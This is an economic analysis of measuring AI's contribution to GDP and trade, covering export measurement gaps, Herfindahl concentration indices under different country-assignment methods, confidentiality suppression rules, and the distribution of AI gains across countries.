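Most estimates of AI's contribution to growth focus on investment in data centres and their equipment. This spending is now about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to Furman, which implies a GDP of about $34 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $62 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or less than 0.2% of GDP. If a third of its sales were foreign throughout, its exports rose by about 0.06% of GDP. A statistical office could miss all of those exports without much effect on measured US growth, but the omission would badly distort the figures for computer services.

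Building AI infrastructure also creates a cross-border measurement problem, because American companies design many of the chips that Asian factories make. Suppose the United States imports a server for 100, of which 40 pays for an American design. If statisticians record the import of 100 but no export of the design, US GDP is 40 too low. Carpinelli and colleagues give this as one reason official figures may understate AI's contribution. They also warn that statistical agencies may wrongly count some servers as inputs that companies use up, rather than as investment.

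Evidence for productivity gains is weaker. Soto and colleagues compared industries by their exposure to AI. Labour productivity growth, averaged over four quarters, was 1.49 in the most exposed industries in early 2026 and 0.17 in the least exposed. But it had been 2.06 in the most exposed industries in early 2021, before ChatGPT, so the gap may have little to do with AI. Carollo and colleagues also think that the effect on total US productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

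A column published by the IMF (2026) argues that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count huge capital outlays, and understate its wider impact because they miss productivity gains that spread to other businesses. The first claim is a better criticism of how people read the data than of the data themselves, because GDP subtracts imported equipment, and building a data centre is production whether or not it later pays off. The second claim is partly right. If AI helps a company sell more, GDP includes the extra sales, but the accounts do not link them to AI. Poor price indices can also hide improvements in services.

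### The direction and size of known errors

The table shows how each gap affects measured GDP. "Real" marks errors that arise only when statisticians adjust for prices. The sizes come from different years and industries, so their sum would be meaningless.

| Gap | Selling country | Buying country | World total | Size, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's statistics miss an export | Too low | None | Too low | About 0.06% of US GDP if they missed the whole rise in Anthropic's foreign sales over a year |
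| Buyer's statistics miss a company's import | None | Too high | Too high | No estimate for AI |
| Data centre's country follows the location rule and headquarters' country the payment rule | Too high in the two countries combined | None | Too high | 40 per 100 of sales in the four-country sale; the reverse mix gives an equal error the other way |
| Billing entity passes the customer's payment on | None | None | None for GDP; exports too high | Exports of 260 from one sale of 100 |
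| Group moves ownership of a model abroad for tax reasons | Too low where the researchers work, too high where the owner is | None | None | For all US multinationals, about 2% of US productivity by 2008 |
| Compilers leave out investment in training | Too low | None | Too low | Up to $19.2 billion for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Early estimates assume that companies' input costs move with sales | None | Too high if API bills grow faster than sales | Too high | No estimate |
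| Price index for model access falls too slowly | Real GDP too low | Real GDP too high if companies buy it, unaffected if households do | None if companies buy it, too low if households do | Annual price fall of 7% or 40%, depending on the index |
| Company replaces a domestic contractor with a cheaper foreign API | Real GDP too low at the buyer's prices | Real GDP too high | None | 0.08 points of growth if work worth 0.1% of GDP moves at an 80% discount |
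| Free use of chatbots goes unrecorded | Too low | None | Too low | For ChatGPT, $3.8 billion a year at cost or $92 billion at the subscription price |

An error in the level of GDP distorts the measured increase only if the error changes. Suppose statisticians always miss 5 units of a country's AI exports. If true exports rise from 20 to 30, recorded exports rise from 15 to 25, and the increase of 10 is correct. If they always miss a quarter of exports instead, they record an increase of only 7.5. Because AI sales are growing quickly, errors proportional to sales are more worrying.

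Several of the errors cancel out in the world total, so they have little effect on claims about how much AI adds to world growth. But they can seriously distort claims about which countries receive the money.

### Measuring concentration

A country's share is its sales divided by everyone's sales. The Herfindahl index combines the shares into one measure of concentration:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

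Here s₁ is the first country's share in per cent, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n countries. If one country has the full 100 per cent, the index is 100², or 10,000. If four countries have equal shares, it is 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones.

Suppose the world buys 100 of AI services in five sales. These figures are invented.

| Amount | Billing country | Data centre | Model's owner | User |
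|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| 20 | Ireland | Germany | United States | Germany |
| 20 | Ireland | United States | United States | India |
| 15 | Ireland | India | United States | India |
| 20 | China | China | China | China |

An analyst can assign each sale to any of the four countries in its row. The total is 100 whichever countries the analyst chooses, so the amounts below are also percentage shares.

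| Country | By billing | By data centre | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 45 | 80 | 25 |
| Ireland | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| India | 0 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| China | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Herfindahl index** | **4,050** | **3,050** | **6,800** | **2,650** |

Ireland ranks first when sales are counted by billing location, the United States when they are counted by data centre or owner, and India when they are counted by user. The same five sales look more than twice as concentrated by owner as by user. If the US group billed all its customers from the United States, Ireland's share by billing would fall from 55% to zero and the concentration index by billing would rise to 6,800, even though no work had moved.

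None of the four columns shows income. If 30% of each sale goes to the data centre and 70% to the model's owner, the United States earns 69.5% of the income, China 20%, Germany 6% and India 4.5%, which gives an index of about 5,290. Splitting sales this way is the best way to work out which countries earn money from producing AI, but it requires cost data that labs seldom publish.

The results change again when the calculation covers only trade. By billing country, exports total 55, all from Ireland. By data centre, the only export is the American centre's sale of 20 to India. The index for exports is 10,000 in both cases, although the exporting country and the amount differ.

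Concentration also needs separate indices for countries and companies. If four American labs and one Chinese lab each had 20% of sales, the index by owner's country would still be 6,800, but the index by company would be only 2,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. That threshold is for companies competing in one market and has no obvious meaning for countries.

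### How confidentiality rules remove data

Hiding any total that comes from only one or two companies protects their individual figures, but a total from many companies can still give one away if that company is large enough. Some offices therefore use the p-per-cent rule, which tests how closely the second-largest company could estimate the largest company's figure:

hide the total if T − x₁ − x₂ < p × x₁

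T is the total, x₁ and x₂ are the two largest companies' figures, and p is the margin of safety, which the office sets.

Suppose three labs sell model access worth 100 to Singapore. The largest sells 70, the second 22 and the third 8. If the office published the total, the second lab could subtract its own 22 and conclude that the largest lab sells at most 78, which is only 11% above the true figure. With p at 15%, the test compares the sales left after removing the two largest labs, 100 − 70 − 22 = 8, with 15% of the largest lab's sales, 0.15 × 70 = 10.5. Since 8 is less than 10.5, the office hides the total.

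If the labs had sold 45, 30 and 25 to Singapore, the test would compare 25 with 6.75 and the office could publish. If sales the next year were 70, 22 and 8, the index by company would rise from 3,550 to 5,448, and the office would stop publishing the series because the market had become more concentrated.

When a statistical office hides one number, it often has to hide a second to protect the first. Suppose US sales to Asia are 400, made up of 200 to Japan, 100 to India and 100 to Singapore. If the office hides only Singapore's figure, anyone can find it by subtracting the other two from 400. The office therefore has to hide another figure, such as India's, even if many companies sell there. Readers then learn only that India and Singapore together bought 200.

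Publishing the Herfindahl index instead of the total is not always safe either. If the office released the index of 5,448 along with the total of 100, the second lab could work out that the largest lab's sales were exactly 70, if it knew there were only three sellers. Even someone outside the industry could calculate that the largest share was at most 73.8%, the square root of the index written as a fraction (0.5448).

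An office can combine countries into regions, delay the figures, or ask the dominant lab for permission to publish them. Permission would be the most useful option for AI because it keeps the detail, and a lab that already publishes its regional revenue has less to lose by agreeing. Combining countries protects the lab but can hide the concentration that analysts want to study.

### Current shares of exports, revenue and computing

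The ranking of digital exporters depends on the method. Ireland and the Netherlands had 53% of OECD computer services exports in 2016. Even if they split that share equally, it would contribute about 1,400 to the concentration index. Hidalgo and colleagues assign sales to the country of a company's headquarters, and they found a US surplus of about $600 billion in digital trade when the world total was about $1 trillion. If both figures refer to similar years, American companies made at least 60% of the exports, which implies an index of at least 3,600. Neither estimate measures AI separately.

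UNCTAD's *Digital services exports are growing fast* (2026) warns that the least developed countries are not keeping pace. This is evidence about who sells digital services of all kinds, from accounting to software. A country can fall behind in those exports while its companies make good use of imported AI.

Anthropic expected annualised revenue of more than $65 billion in September 2026 and OpenAI more than $40 billion. Large companies such as Google do not report their model sales separately, so the size of the whole market is uncertain. If many small sellers earned another $45 billion between them, the index by company would be about 2,590. If they earned $105 billion, it would be about 1,320. Whether the market looks highly concentrated therefore depends on the size of these other sales. The index would be higher in both cases if a few large companies made most of them.

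Open-weight models could reduce the leading labs' share. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models. But these models have made large gains on low-cost platforms that route requests to many suppliers. These platforms tend to serve heavy users with technical skills, so the gains may be an early sign of a wider shift or may only reflect unusually price-conscious customers.

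Computing is also concentrated. About half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, and Carpinelli and colleagues say a substantial share of the rest is in China. They also cite an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of the global cloud market. The Federal Reserve's data file gives capital spending by large technology companies, which shows who is adding capacity.

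| Company | Q1 2019, $ billion | Q1 2026, $ billion | Share in Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3.3 | 44.2 | 28% |
| Alphabet | 4.6 | 35.7 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 30.9 | 20% |
| Meta | 3.8 | 19.0 | 12% |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | 0.4 | 26.3 | 17% |
| **Total** | **14.8** | **156.1** | **100%** |

Within this group, the index fell from about 2,470 to between 2,010 and 2,150, depending on how Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave split their combined 17% of spending. Spending rose more than tenfold but became slightly less concentrated. All the companies have American headquarters, however, so the index by owner's country is 10,000 in both years. The data exclude Chinese companies and leased data centres, but include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI.

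### Which countries gain

There is a good case that the gains from AI are going mainly to a few rich countries and to the owners of capital. American companies own most of the leading models and much of the computing power. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch.

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) simulates the income gains from AI by 2040. The result depends on whether poorer countries catch up in digital infrastructure and AI use.

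| Scenario | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Better infrastructure in low-income countries | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Better infrastructure and broad AI adoption | Not given | 14% | 15% |

Percentages can make the gains look more equal than they are. If income per person is $50,000 in a rich country and $1,000 in a poor one, a 14% gain in the rich country is worth $7,000 per person, while a 15% gain in the poor one is worth $150. In the WTO's simulations, the cost of renting capital rises by about 14 percentage points relative to wages, which favours people who own machines and companies over people who live on their pay. But pay becomes slightly more equal, because AI takes over more of the work of skilled employees.

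The argument that gains spread to users starts with low prices. If a company spends 10 on foreign API access instead of 50 on translation, it saves 40 and the lab earns 10 in revenue. If competition cuts the lab's price to 5, the company saves 45. But if every lab cuts its prices in the same proportion and customers buy the same amount, the Herfindahl index doesn't change, because it is calculated from each lab's share of revenue. It therefore misses the shift in benefits to users.

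Countries that make hardware gain as well. Carpinelli and colleagues found that US imports of servers, largely from Mexico and Vietnam, almost doubled in the first three quarters of 2025. The WTO expected world goods trade to grow by 3.9% in 2026, with AI-related trade more than offsetting disruption from conflict in the Middle East (Ruberry, 2026, *AI export growth will offset trade disruptions this year, WTO says*). But exports overstate what the assembling countries earn, because those countries import many of the parts.

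Both cases can be right, since a few labs can earn most of the revenue while millions of customers save more than they pay. Much depends on whether users in poorer countries can benefit from low prices. According to the WTO, fewer than a third of companies in low-income and lower-middle-income countries use AI. Low prices do little to help a business without reliable electricity or internet access.

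Gains may also be uneven within a country, because displaced workers such as the translators lose income until they find other jobs. For now, there is stronger evidence that production and investment are concentrated than that users are gaining widely. This is because companies report revenue and capital spending, while economists must infer users' gains from prices and from productivity figures that have barely moved.
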